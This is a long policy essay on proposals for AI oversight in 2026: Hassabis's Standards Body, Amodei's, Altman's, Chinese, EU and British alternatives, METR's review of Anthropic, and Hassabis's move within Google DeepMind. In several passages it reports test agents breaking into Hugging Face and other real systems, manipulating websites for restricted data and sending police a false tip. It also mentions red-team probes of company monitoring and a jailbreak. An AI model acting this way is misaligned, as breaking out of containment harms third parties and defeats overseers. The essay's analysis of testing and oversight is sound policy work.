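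The security company Sophos sees these episodes as a familiar kind of failure. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar argues that the main lesson from an OpenAI test agent's break-in at the AI company Hugging Face was about containment, and that it applies to Anthropic too. Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented its incidents, but it also wants models to behave well when isolation fails. Both are right, but a Standards Body should start with isolation because it can control its own from the first day. It would also have to protect itself from outsiders. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

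### What METR could see and publish

METR's work at Anthropic shows how much a company may reveal to outsiders when no law compels it. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly for data analysis. The Standards Body would need six or seven full-time staff on this one question to put the same effort into a 30-day review.

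Even then, Lorica notes, METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR's answer was also uncertain. On Anthropic's main index of model ability, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

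Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published assessment. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and to disclose that Anthropic had used this right and whether the findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. This is a serious reason, because faster AI development was the danger METR was studying, but it is also convenient for a company with competitors. Readers cannot tell how much of the missing evidence would have helped those competitors.

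Private access was still valuable. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not doubled the pace. In the private version, its central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

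METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Without the private report, outsiders would have had much less reason to suspect that.

Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full assessment. For routine reviews, a law could let the Standards Body decide what to publish after hearing a company's objections, and let the supervising agency read everything. The public won't learn much from the auditors that AI companies have promised to hire unless those auditors have similar rights.

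Anthropic has been more open in at least one respect. It signed an agreement for METR to investigate the four testing incidents, initially for eight weeks, and will let its employees share confidential information with the investigators.

### Why testing is still worthwhile

Tests detect common failures much more reliably than rare ones. If a model misbehaves once in 1,000 uses, 10,000 independent trials will almost certainly reveal the problem, because the chance of seeing no failures is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. Developers can then fix it before millions of people use the model.

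Outside testers have already found flaws that developers then fixed. After Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak in Fable 5, Anthropic trained a classifier against it. Reviews of a company's reasoning can help too. METR (2025) examined Anthropic's first report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work and asked for more evidence than the drafts contained, which led Anthropic to revise the report several times.

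Preparing for METR's investigation also helped Anthropic find the fourth testing incident. The company's original search had missed some runs with internet access, and staff noticed them while gathering records to send to METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious. It has since added tests for the behaviour it missed, including a misconfigured exercise that a model cannot solve within the rules.

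Other outside work has tested the systems that monitor AI agents inside companies. METR says one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems in early 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, with help from Redwood Research, also revealed new weaknesses. These tests are especially useful because a company can strengthen its monitoring without knowing exactly how a future model will misbehave.

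The Standards Body could also limit the damage from failures its tests miss by tying the size of a release to the strength of the evidence. After 10,000 clean trials, the body might allow 10,000 uses a day, which would keep the expected number of failures to about three a day at most. The developer could expand access as it gathered more evidence from monitoring real use. Anthropic and OpenAI both used limited previews in 2026, so the idea is practical for models that run on a company's own computers. Limiting use this way would not work for open-weight models, so the body would need much stronger evidence before letting a developer publish one.

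## How did other AI companies and governments respond, and what do they want instead?

Leaders across the AI industry praised Hassabis's essay within a week, though most committed to very little. His two main rivals, Amodei and Altman, had already published their own plans. China wants a global organisation that no single country leads, the European Union already has binding rules for the most capable models, and Britain hopes to get the G20 to agree on common principles in 2027.

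### What the praise amounted to

Kahn reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who by 2026 ran Microsoft's AI division, endorsed his former co-founder's idea, as did Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the heads of the technology companies Block and Box. Kahn does not quote these four, so it is hard to tell how much of the plan they accepted. According to The Information, most people called the proposal "thoughtful", while Nadella called it "important" and the investor Chamath Palihapitiya called it "well reasoned". The actor and investor Ashton Kutcher wrote "agreed", the only one of these comments that plainly accepts the proposal.

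Sam Altman, among others, called the essay "thoughtful". He had published a different plan two weeks earlier and did not withdraw it, so his praise was more courtesy to a rival than support. Elon Musk called the essay "a thoughtful framework overall and certainly a good starting point for discussions". This was generous, since he co-founded OpenAI partly because he feared Google would control very powerful AI, but it left him free to reject the plan later.

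David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI czar, had generally opposed technology regulation and anything that looked like licensing. According to Kahn, he saw merit in Hassabis's proposal and preferred it to direct government regulation of frontier AI. He may still have wanted neither. He may also have had only the voluntary stage in mind, because requiring models to pass a test before they go on sale is very close to licensing.

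Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the framework "excellent", according to Axios. He said everyone agreed that third parties should test AI systems and use the results to develop standards for policymakers. That point is narrower than the framework itself, and people who wanted a government regulator could agree with it too.

Carmi Levy, an independent technology analyst whom Kahn quotes, called the proposal a "self-serving roadmap" for an industry that would race ahead whatever harm it caused.

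OpenAI and Anthropic gave better evidence of support in September, when they were working with Google on a standards body. But the three companies reportedly planned to launch it without the federal oversight Hassabis had asked for.

### Amodei's aviation model

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares powerful AI to cars, aircraft and medicines, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if their makers are careless. He would model AI regulation on agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies each new type of airliner before it can carry passengers and can ground it later. Developers would have to submit frontier models to testing and audits, and the government could block or reverse a release.

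Testing would be compulsory for any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. It would cover four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. Developers would also have to secure their models' weights and report serious incidents promptly. The government could block a model only because of the four dangers, and Amodei wants protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Protection against arbitrary decisions might have helped Anthropic days later, when the government issued its order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

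Axios summarised Amodei's plan as a federal agency with power to block a model "from Day 1". Amodei does not use that phrase, and he leaves open whether the testers would be an agency like the FAA or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. With private testers, his system would be much like Hassabis's. The main differences are that Amodei's has no voluntary stage and gives the final decision to the government.

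Amodei used to favor lighter regulation. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have forced companies to do useless paperwork while missing the real dangers. Anthropic had seen this happen with its own voluntary safety rules, and Amodei warns that unimportant requirements can easily take up 95% of compliance effort. The company therefore backed laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and test results. He thinks Claude Mythos Preview has since proved that the danger is real.

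Hassabis would make the tests compulsory only after they had proved "effective and robust". Amodei's approach seems right for cyberattacks, where the danger already exists and testers can check whether an attack works. His approach is harder to defend for loss of control, because researchers do not yet know how to build a test that represents real use. A law could make cyber tests binding first and add the others as they improve.

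The FAA's record also shows that a public agency can still depend on the industry it regulates. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI agency that could not pay for its own experts might likewise end up accepting what a company's engineers told it.

By the end of November, Amodei wanted a stronger law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks for "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with some. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that President Trump and six AI companies signed in September, has related provisions, including audits and internal controls, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence'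 Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Amodei also wants companies to assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and he wants the government to be able to block either step. This would include models that are never sold, which Hassabis's 30-day review does not cover.

Hassabis and Amodei may also differ on the role of the states. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei saying that a federal law should mostly set a minimum that states could exceed, and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits. Hassabis's essay does not mention state laws or liability.

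### Altman's international forum

Altman proposed a US-led international forum in the Financial Times on 1 July. It would set standards, analyse AI's abilities and risks impartially, and make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". Government representatives, independent technical experts and others would take part, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

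He named the IAEA as one model, along with aviation safety rules and international financial standards. At a summit in India earlier in 2026, he had already said the world might need "something like an IAEA" that could respond rapidly to change, as Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* reported. The IAEA can be slow, as its dealings with Iran show, so copying it would not be enough to provide that speed.

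According to Axios, the forum would certify countries, companies and safety standards, using access to frontier models and markets as leverage. Unlike Hassabis's plan, this gives other governments a reason to join, because only countries that accepted the rules would get the best models.

The offer is valuable only while the best models are American and closed. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had nearly caught up with them by July. If developers publish the weights of models this capable, a government can get most of the benefit without accepting anyone's rules. Some governments might also hesitate to depend on a forum led by the United States, which had cut off all foreign users from two Anthropic models weeks before Altman's article.

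Altman wrote that "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules" and that a few companies in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions, in a passage reproduced by the blogger Reece (2026). This position is in tension with OpenAI's part in the autumn plan for an industry body without federal oversight.

SiliconANGLE said the open question was enforcement, because inspectors can examine aircraft and enrichment plants but can see little of what happens in the data centres where companies train models. It also cited analysts at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, who wanted the G7 to accept the industry's help with standards only if the result was enforceable.

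### The three plans side by side

| | Hassabis | Amodei | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model | FINRA | FAA | IAEA, aviation safety rules and financial standards |
| Who decides | The Standards Body, under federal oversight | The government, after tests by an agency or authorised private groups | A US-led forum of governments, technical experts and others |
| When it binds | After a voluntary stage of unstated length | Once Congress passes the law | When a country or company takes part in return for access |
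| Who pays | Mostly the AI industry | He does not say | Published accounts mention no funding plan |
| How far it reaches | Frontier-class models from any country that companies deploy in the US | The US first, then a coalition of democracies | Any country or company that follows the rules |

The plans could be combined, although the slogans "FINRA for AI", "FAA for AI" and "IAEA for AI" make them sound like alternatives. Altman's forum could agree on standards, Hassabis's Standards Body could run the tests, and a government agency could make the binding decisions that Amodei wants. American courts are also more likely to accept a private tester if an agency makes the final decisions.

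Amodei's coalition would be harder to reconcile with the other two. Its members would share advanced chips and chipmaking equipment and deny them to adversaries. He hopes more countries will join as membership becomes more attractive. But a government that cannot buy the chips has little reason to help enforce the coalition's safety rules, at least until it is invited to join.

### Slowing down together or alone

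Hassabis's essay only briefly mentions "coordinating a slowdown" among the Frontier Labs, but within weeks the idea had much wider support. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI research. The signatories wanted the option of a slowdown, not an immediate one, because no company or country would readily slow down alone. One signatory commented that the effort had to be international and that doing it badly could make things worse.

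Altman said OpenAI had paused its own model training because one of its test agents broke into Hugging Face, and he later told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September Amodei published an essay asking the whole industry to slow down. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) lists Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Nadella among those who agreed. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia could sell fewer chips in a slowdown, had publicly disagreed with the idea two days earlier.

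On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic, acting on its own, had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the passage in which Amodei writes that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no safety incident had prompted the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

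The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated that the 42-day delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 6% of the delay (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Lifland thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the company can start in January with better methods than it had in November.

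Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on improving later models. Amodei wants a law requiring every company to wait 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, by only 126 days.

| Measure | Until AI can fully automate AI research | Until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Until superintelligence |
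|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for each new model | About 2 months (for 60–90 days) | About 3.5–5 months (for 60–90 days) | 126 days |

The first two columns are Lifland's medians and the last comes from Gould and Bostock. The agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model. The figures are also very uncertain, and they assume the waits apply throughout the period. But the reasoning behind them is plausible. If every new model has to wait, the delays can add up over several generations, whereas Anthropic has delayed only one training run. Even the longer waits have a limited effect, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

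Anthropic's delay could still have been useful despite the 2-to-3-day figure. Amodei's stated aim was to make one model safer and harder to steal, and six weeks of work could achieve that even if dangerous capabilities arrived almost on schedule. But the figure makes his talk of sacrifice less impressive, because losing three days would use up less than 2% of a 6-to-12-month lead over Chinese developers, while losing six weeks would use up 12% to 23%.

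Critics want AI development to pause or stop. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares it to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first thought Amodei was offering to slow down to 50, but revised that to 85 after reading the details, and he wants the car to stop. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because an authoritarian state might then build the most powerful AI first.

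Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long it will take to make very powerful AI safe. Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, in which case a slowdown among American companies might be enough. Lifland expects the work to take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary. If Lifland is right, Hassabis's coordinated slowdown would fail unless Chinese companies took part.

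A company acting alone needs no exemption from competition law and can start immediately, but it has no control over its rivals. Hassabis's version could bind all the Frontier Labs, which would remove much of the disadvantage of going first. The AI Futures Project's estimates suggest that, to have much effect, such an agreement would have to limit research as well as postpone training runs. If the labs only postponed their training runs, a nominal six-week delay could set them back by just a few days.

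### From the American market to the rest of the world

Hassabis hopes that a US standard will become the starting point for an international one. The simplest route is through trade. A foreign company that wants American customers would have to submit its model for testing. After paying for the tests and fixing the flaws, it would probably sell the same version everywhere. Other governments could then adopt the standard easily, because their companies would already meet it. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* points out that access to the US market is the only reason Hassabis gives a foreign developer to submit.

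How well this works depends on how much a company sells in the United States and whether it can launch elsewhere during the review. For example, a foreign lab that expected a new model to earn $1.2 billion a year, a quarter of it from Americans, would give up about $100 million in sales if it delayed the launch everywhere for a 30-day review. If it delayed only the American launch, it would give up $25 million. The model would still be tested under the American rule, but people in other countries would be using it before the results were known.

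Kahn compares the idea to drug regulation, where many countries' regulators rely heavily on the FDA's decisions. Britain formalized this reliance in January 2024, when its medicines regulator began offering a faster procedure for drugs that the FDA or one of several other trusted regulators has already approved. Small countries have even more reason to rely on another country's AI tests than on its drug reviews, since few of them could afford the computing power and specialists to run their own.

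But countries mostly rely on the FDA when it approves a drug. If it rejects one, another country can still approve it, and the harm falls mainly on that country's own patients. For an AI standard to work, other countries would have to follow its rejections too. If the Standards Body rejected a model that was good at hacking and one other country allowed it, criminals could use it from there to attack hospitals anywhere.

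Other countries would also have to trust the Standards Body. Aviation regulators used to follow the FAA closely, but after the second 737 MAX crash in March 2019, China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before the United States did. European officials later did their own review before letting it fly again, which was possible because they had their own engineers and could study the design. A foreign government would find it much harder to check the Standards Body's work, because its best tests would be secret and its findings on weapons might be classified. Letting allied experts see the tests would help, but each extra person with access would make a leak more likely.

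Strict American rules could drive some users towards foreign models. Kahn's newsletter links to a report that Hugging Face had turned to a Chinese model to fight off an autonomous cyberattack because the guardrails on American models had hindered its defence. If the United States banned models that had not passed its tests, it would need an exception for such emergencies, or tests that let verified defenders use models with fewer restrictions.

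### Models that nobody sells

Controlling market access gives a regulator no influence over a model that its owner never intends to sell, such as the military models that worry Kahn. This applies to American models as much as to Chinese ones. Hassabis would require a pass for deployment in the US market, but he does not say whether a model built for the Pentagon would need one.

Amodei gives military AI more attention but would let governments use it. His coalition would cooperate on AI-powered drones, intelligence and secure computing for classified work. He would also limit how governments use AI against their own people. Courts and lawmakers, as well as commanders, would oversee fully autonomous weapons, and governments could not use them at home. These rules could protect citizens from their own government, but a rival country would have no way to know what the coalition's secret models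 could do.

An agreement that covered military models would probably have to rely on counting chips and inspecting data centres, because no government will hand its best military system to a foreign testing body 30 days before using it.

### China's alternative

China rejects American leadership of any global body. After the discussions in June, it called for an AI organisation open to all countries, according to ITPro. Premier Li Qiang had already proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. In Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping presented China as a strong supporter of open-source AI, Kahn reports. Xi argued that countries should develop AI together and that no country should dominate it. He also offered Chinese technology and training to developing nations.

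Xi's offer directly challenges Altman's forum, which would offer access to American models in exchange for following rules. Xi offers access with fewer visible conditions, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model keeps it even if relations with Beijing worsen. His speech also eased speculation that China might restrict exports of its most advanced models. The Chinese offer could be more attractive to a poor country that mainly wants affordable AI, but it does little for a country worried about how criminals will use the same models.

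China regulates AI more strictly at home. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms if the service could influence public opinion. Much of the checking is for political content and other material that Chinese law forbids. The Chinese government therefore already accepts that governments may examine AI before public release, but it tests for very different things than Hassabis wants.

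A Chinese company would also have reasons not to trust an American tester. In the week after the essay, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the United States would investigate whether Chinese developers had improperly used American companies' technology. Moonshot might not want to give an unreleased model to a body that the same government supervises. Secrecy would matter less for open-weight models, since Moonshot would soon publish the weights anyway, but a hostile review could still drive away customers.

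Limited cooperation between the US and China looks possible. Amodei notes that the White House took steps in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The two governments can warn each other about an AI system that has escaped control even if they don't agree on who should approve new models.

### The European Union's binding rules

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different kinds of task. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the starting threshold that Google suggests for the United States. Developers of these models must notify the European Commission, test the models (including by attacking them), reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft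 and report serious incidents.

The Act gave the Commission power to enforce these duties from 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand access to a model to evaluate it, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. These powers also apply to foreign companies that offer their models in the EU.

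The European system is therefore already compulsory, while Hassabis's would begin as voluntary. But a developer in Europe does most of the testing itself and does not need a pass before release, and the Commission usually steps in afterwards. The later stage of Hassabis's plan would be stricter at launch, when strictness matters most for open-weight models because nobody can recall them. The two systems could share evidence, and a company that had passed the American tests could use the results to meet part of its European duties. However, the EU is unlikely to let an American body decide whether a company has obeyed European law. The AI Act also exempts military and national security uses, a gap that Hassabis's plan shares.

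Europe's experience also shows a limit of the market-access argument, which is that a company that dislikes a rule can withhold its product instead of changing it. In 2024 Meta blamed unpredictable regulation for its decision not to offer its new multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU. Few large developers would give up American customers so easily, but one that earned little in the United States might.

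### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, made his own proposal on 30 November, the day Amodei announced Anthropic's delay. He called on nations, in remarks to a parliamentary committee, to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to secure a "Manchester Compact". The compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

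Burnham cited a cyberattack the week before on the ministry responsible for pensions and employment, in which AI seemed to have played a part, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody can reliably show they will work on more powerful systems. If that is right, the independent checks in the compact would face the same problem as Hassabis's tests.

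The G20 includes the United States, China and the EU, so a compact could reach governments that would not join an American body. Britain has brought the United States and China together before, when both signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in 2023. But the G20 works by consensus and cannot punish a member that breaks an agreement. The United States and China are also more likely to agree on a broad principle than on who may inspect their laboratories.

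Hassabis wants one country to build a working system and hopes that international agreement will follow. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants the agreement first and is leaving a dedicated British AI law until later, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home. If the G20 talks stall, Britain could reach the end of 2027 with neither an international agreement nor its own AI law.

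## What changed when Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind?

Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind day to day on 5 August 2026, 22 days after he published his essay. He then had more time to promote the Standards Body, but he no longer directly controlled one of the laboratories it would test.

### The private campaign

Hassabis spent months briefing the Trump administration, the heads of other leading laboratories and European officials before publishing his proposal, Axios reported. In August, The Wall Street Journal cited people familiar with the matter as saying he had discussed parts of the plan early in the summer with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Michael Kratsios, one of President Trump's senior technology advisers, according to a summary by ifeng (凤凰网). He was still talking to US officials and other laboratories' leaders in the weeks before he stepped down.

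Bessent had called in the heads of large banks over Claude Mythos Preview in April. Kratsios became director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in 2025, and his office was one of two that asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 in June. Hassabis also had some access to Trump. Axios published a photograph from the G7 lunch in which he is on the president's left, with Sam Altman on the other side.

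It is unclear what Bessent and Kratsios thought of the plan. In July, Hassabis was upbeat about the administration's reaction, but he was trying to build support, so he had good reason to sound optimistic.

The Journal's sources also said the organisation would develop safety mechanisms and best practices for building AGI, while the essay is mostly about testing finished models. This slight difference may come only from the wording of a news report. But if Hassabis was discussing rules for development, his private version would have covered some of the dangers that a review in the 30 days before release would miss.

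### The new jobs

Google published two memos to staff as *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026). Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, wrote the first and Hassabis the second. Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. He continued to lead Isomorphic Labs, an Alphabet company that uses AI to discover drugs.

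Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief technology officer and a colleague of Hassabis for more than 13 years, took over daily operations. He oversees Gemini's development, frontier research and the Gemini app teams. His title is senior vice president rather than chief executive, and he reports to Pichai.

Alphabet had no chief scientist before, according to the Reuters report *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role* (Cai, 2026). A spokesperson told Reuters that Hassabis would work on research and strategy related to AGI's effects on society and would have few direct reports. Hassabis adds in his memo that he will advise Pichai on AGI and Kavukcuoglu's team on its work, and will put more effort into Isomorphic. He could therefore give the watchdog only part of his time. Neither memo mentions the watchdog or any regulation.

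On the same day, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with three other prominent researchers to start Discovery Loop, a research company in which Google invested. Alphabet's shares fell 4%, but investors were reacting to all this news at once, so the fall is weak evidence of how much they valued Hassabis.

### Why he moved

Hassabis writes that AGI is close and that he wants "the time and space to focus on the big picture". In July he used the same phrase to describe what researchers need to make AI safe. Pichai adds that Hassabis was already spending much of his time on work outside the company, and that the two had long discussed a role like this. If so, the change was not just a reaction to a bad summer.

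These explanations are on the record, but a company would probably publish something similar about an executive it had pushed aside. Cai notes that Alphabet gave no details of what led to the changes or why they all happened at the same time.

Google also had business reasons to want a change. In May it promised to release its flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, in June. It missed that date and another in mid-July, and the model was still in testing on 10 August, according to Nolan's Fortune article *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026). Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, told Fortune that Google's strongest released model ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories. A Google spokesperson accepted that the company needed to improve at coding and at building AI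 agents.

Google was losing important staff as well. In one week in June, Noam Shazeer, who helped lead Gemini, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, left for Anthropic. Alex Turner, who worked on DeepMind's AI safety team, resigned that month over a Pentagon contract.

The accounts connecting these problems to Hassabis personally come mostly from unnamed people. One DeepMind engineer told Fortune he had never seen Hassabis walk around the Gemini area, but Google replied that Hassabis was often in the London office. Some people who had worked with Hassabis told Reuters in 2025 that he often put science ahead of making money, but his allies inside Google disputed this. A single source told Reuters in August that senior leaders of Google Cloud, which sells AI to businesses, welcomed Kavukcuoglu because they expected him to make Gemini more of a product.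 These accounts give a fair idea of the complaints about Hassabis, but they don't cover what he and Pichai said to each other when they agreed on the change.

Three DeepMind engineers also told Fortune that Google was shifting power from London, where Hassabis founded the laboratory, to its headquarters in Mountain View, California. One of them said Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for a while. Google denied the shift, saying much of the leadership would stay in London and the laboratory would keep its research autonomy. The engineers' account fits two public facts, that the laboratory no longer has a chief executive and that the person who runs it works in California. These facts don't show whether researchers in London have lost any freedom.

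In July, Google DeepMind broke up the separate team behind AlphaFold, the protein research for which Hassabis won his Nobel Prize, according to an article by the Chinese technology publication 机器之心 carried by ifeng. Over the previous year, most of AlphaFold's authors had moved to Gemini and other projects, and some had gone to Isomorphic. The laboratory said it now wanted to advance science with general models like Gemini instead of tackling one problem at a time. The change might have made the job less attractive to Hassabis, but he has not given it as a reason.

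The same article also relays an account from an outlet called Pathfounders. Unnamed industry insiders reportedly told Pathfounders that Hassabis had wanted to leave with Dean. In their account, Google feared that its share price would collapse and persuaded him to become chairman so that he could leave gracefully later. The Reuters and Fortune reports contain nothing similar. Hassabis was still chairman in mid-October, although that does not rule out a later exit.

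Hassabis may have stepped down partly to set up the watchdog, since he was lobbying for it until just before he left. But the lobbying also shows that he could promote the plan while running the laboratory. Cyprus Mail's *From Famagusta roots to AI's top table* (2026) described him as using the move to press for independent oversight, which explains how he used the move rather than why he made it.

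The most likely explanation is that the change suited both sides. Hassabis wanted to focus on the wider consequences of AGI, and Google wanted somebody to focus on its delayed products. Pichai's memo gives both aims. Fortune's first report, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026), described the change as formalising a shift away from daily management. It is unknown how much pressure, if any, Google put on him.

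### More time, but less control over Gemini

Hassabis's loss of control over Google DeepMind matters most during the plan's voluntary stage, when the Standards Body would depend on the laboratories' cooperation. If he were still chief executive, he could submit the company's models first and challenge rivals to do the same, but as chairman he can only recommend that the company do so.

Suppose testers wanted the full 30 days with a new Gemini model, but Google planned to release it in 20. Hassabis could argue for a ten-day delay, but the decision would presumably fall to Kavukcuoglu and Pichai. Both were under pressure to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. Kavukcuoglu told staff in a memo quoted by Axios that they had to work with "absolute intention and velocity". Pichai wrote that Google had "to continue to move fast". Hassabis worried about this kind of haste in his essay, though neither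 man was arguing against safety tests.

Hassabis lost less power than it might seem, because he never had final authority at Google. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, wrote to Pichai to ask the company to reconsider. Google's support for a standards body also doesn't depend entirely on Hassabis, since the company published its own proposal in June.

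Google also backed his efforts after the move. A spokesperson told the Journal that the safety of advanced models was vital to society and that Hassabis was uniquely placed to advance it. This support is useful, but it does not commit Google to fund the Standards Body or delay a model at its request.

Hassabis may now be a more convincing advocate. The heads of rival laboratories no longer have to discuss the plan with the person in charge of launching Gemini, and he has less to gain personally from a rule that slows their releases. He still has a conflict of interest, though a smaller one, because he remains a senior Alphabet executive and advises the people who build Gemini. He also runs Isomorphic, which the Standards Body's rules could affect if the body tested specialised biology models for dangerous abilities.

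These ties would also limit Hassabis's role on the Standards Body's board. Under a rule like the one for FINRA's public governors, he could serve as an industry representative, but he would have to leave Alphabet before taking one of the independent seats.

### From Dumfries House to Dublin

On 17 September Hassabis attended an AI summit that King Charles held at Dumfries House in Scotland. About 30 executives, policymakers and researchers discussed whether shared principles could guide the use of AI. According to Stan (2026), in *We will not lose control of our destiny*, Hassabis said AGI was a few years away and the executives made no public commitments. OpenAI had confirmed two days earlier that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, so the companies could have promised to join or fund it.

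At an international AI summit in Dublin on 14 October, Hassabis called for some kind of international body to set standards for the safe development and use of AI, according to Aristegui Noticias' *Google DeepMind pide estándares internacionales para el desarrollo y uso seguro* (2026). He wanted a certification process that was proportionate to the risks and could adapt quickly as the technology changed. He warned that the system had to be flexible so that regulation would not hold back innovation.

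His immediate concern was a series of incidents in which AI agents had tried to break into real organisations' systems and manipulated websites to obtain restricted information. One agent had sent the police a false tip during an automated test. Hassabis called them "early warning shots", according to The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026). He argued that the incidents had done limited damage because the systems were not yet very powerful, and that serious ones could follow within one or two years unless companies and governments did more about security. That was close to the 18 months he had forecast in July, so his sense of urgency had changed little.

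The certification process resembles the certificate he described on 20VC in April and the frequently updated tests in his essay. His request for proportionality could improve on the essay by allowing stricter checks for open-weight models than for closed ones.

It is less clear whether he still wanted the United States to go first. In the published accounts of the Dublin speech, he does not mention an American body, FINRA or industry funding. He may have left out the American stage because he was speaking in Europe, to an audience that included Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology. Or he may have been returning to the international body he had favoured in the spring. An American body and an international one are compatible, since he had always presented the American body as a first step. But a listener who knew only this speech could easily think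 he wanted a global organisation from the start.

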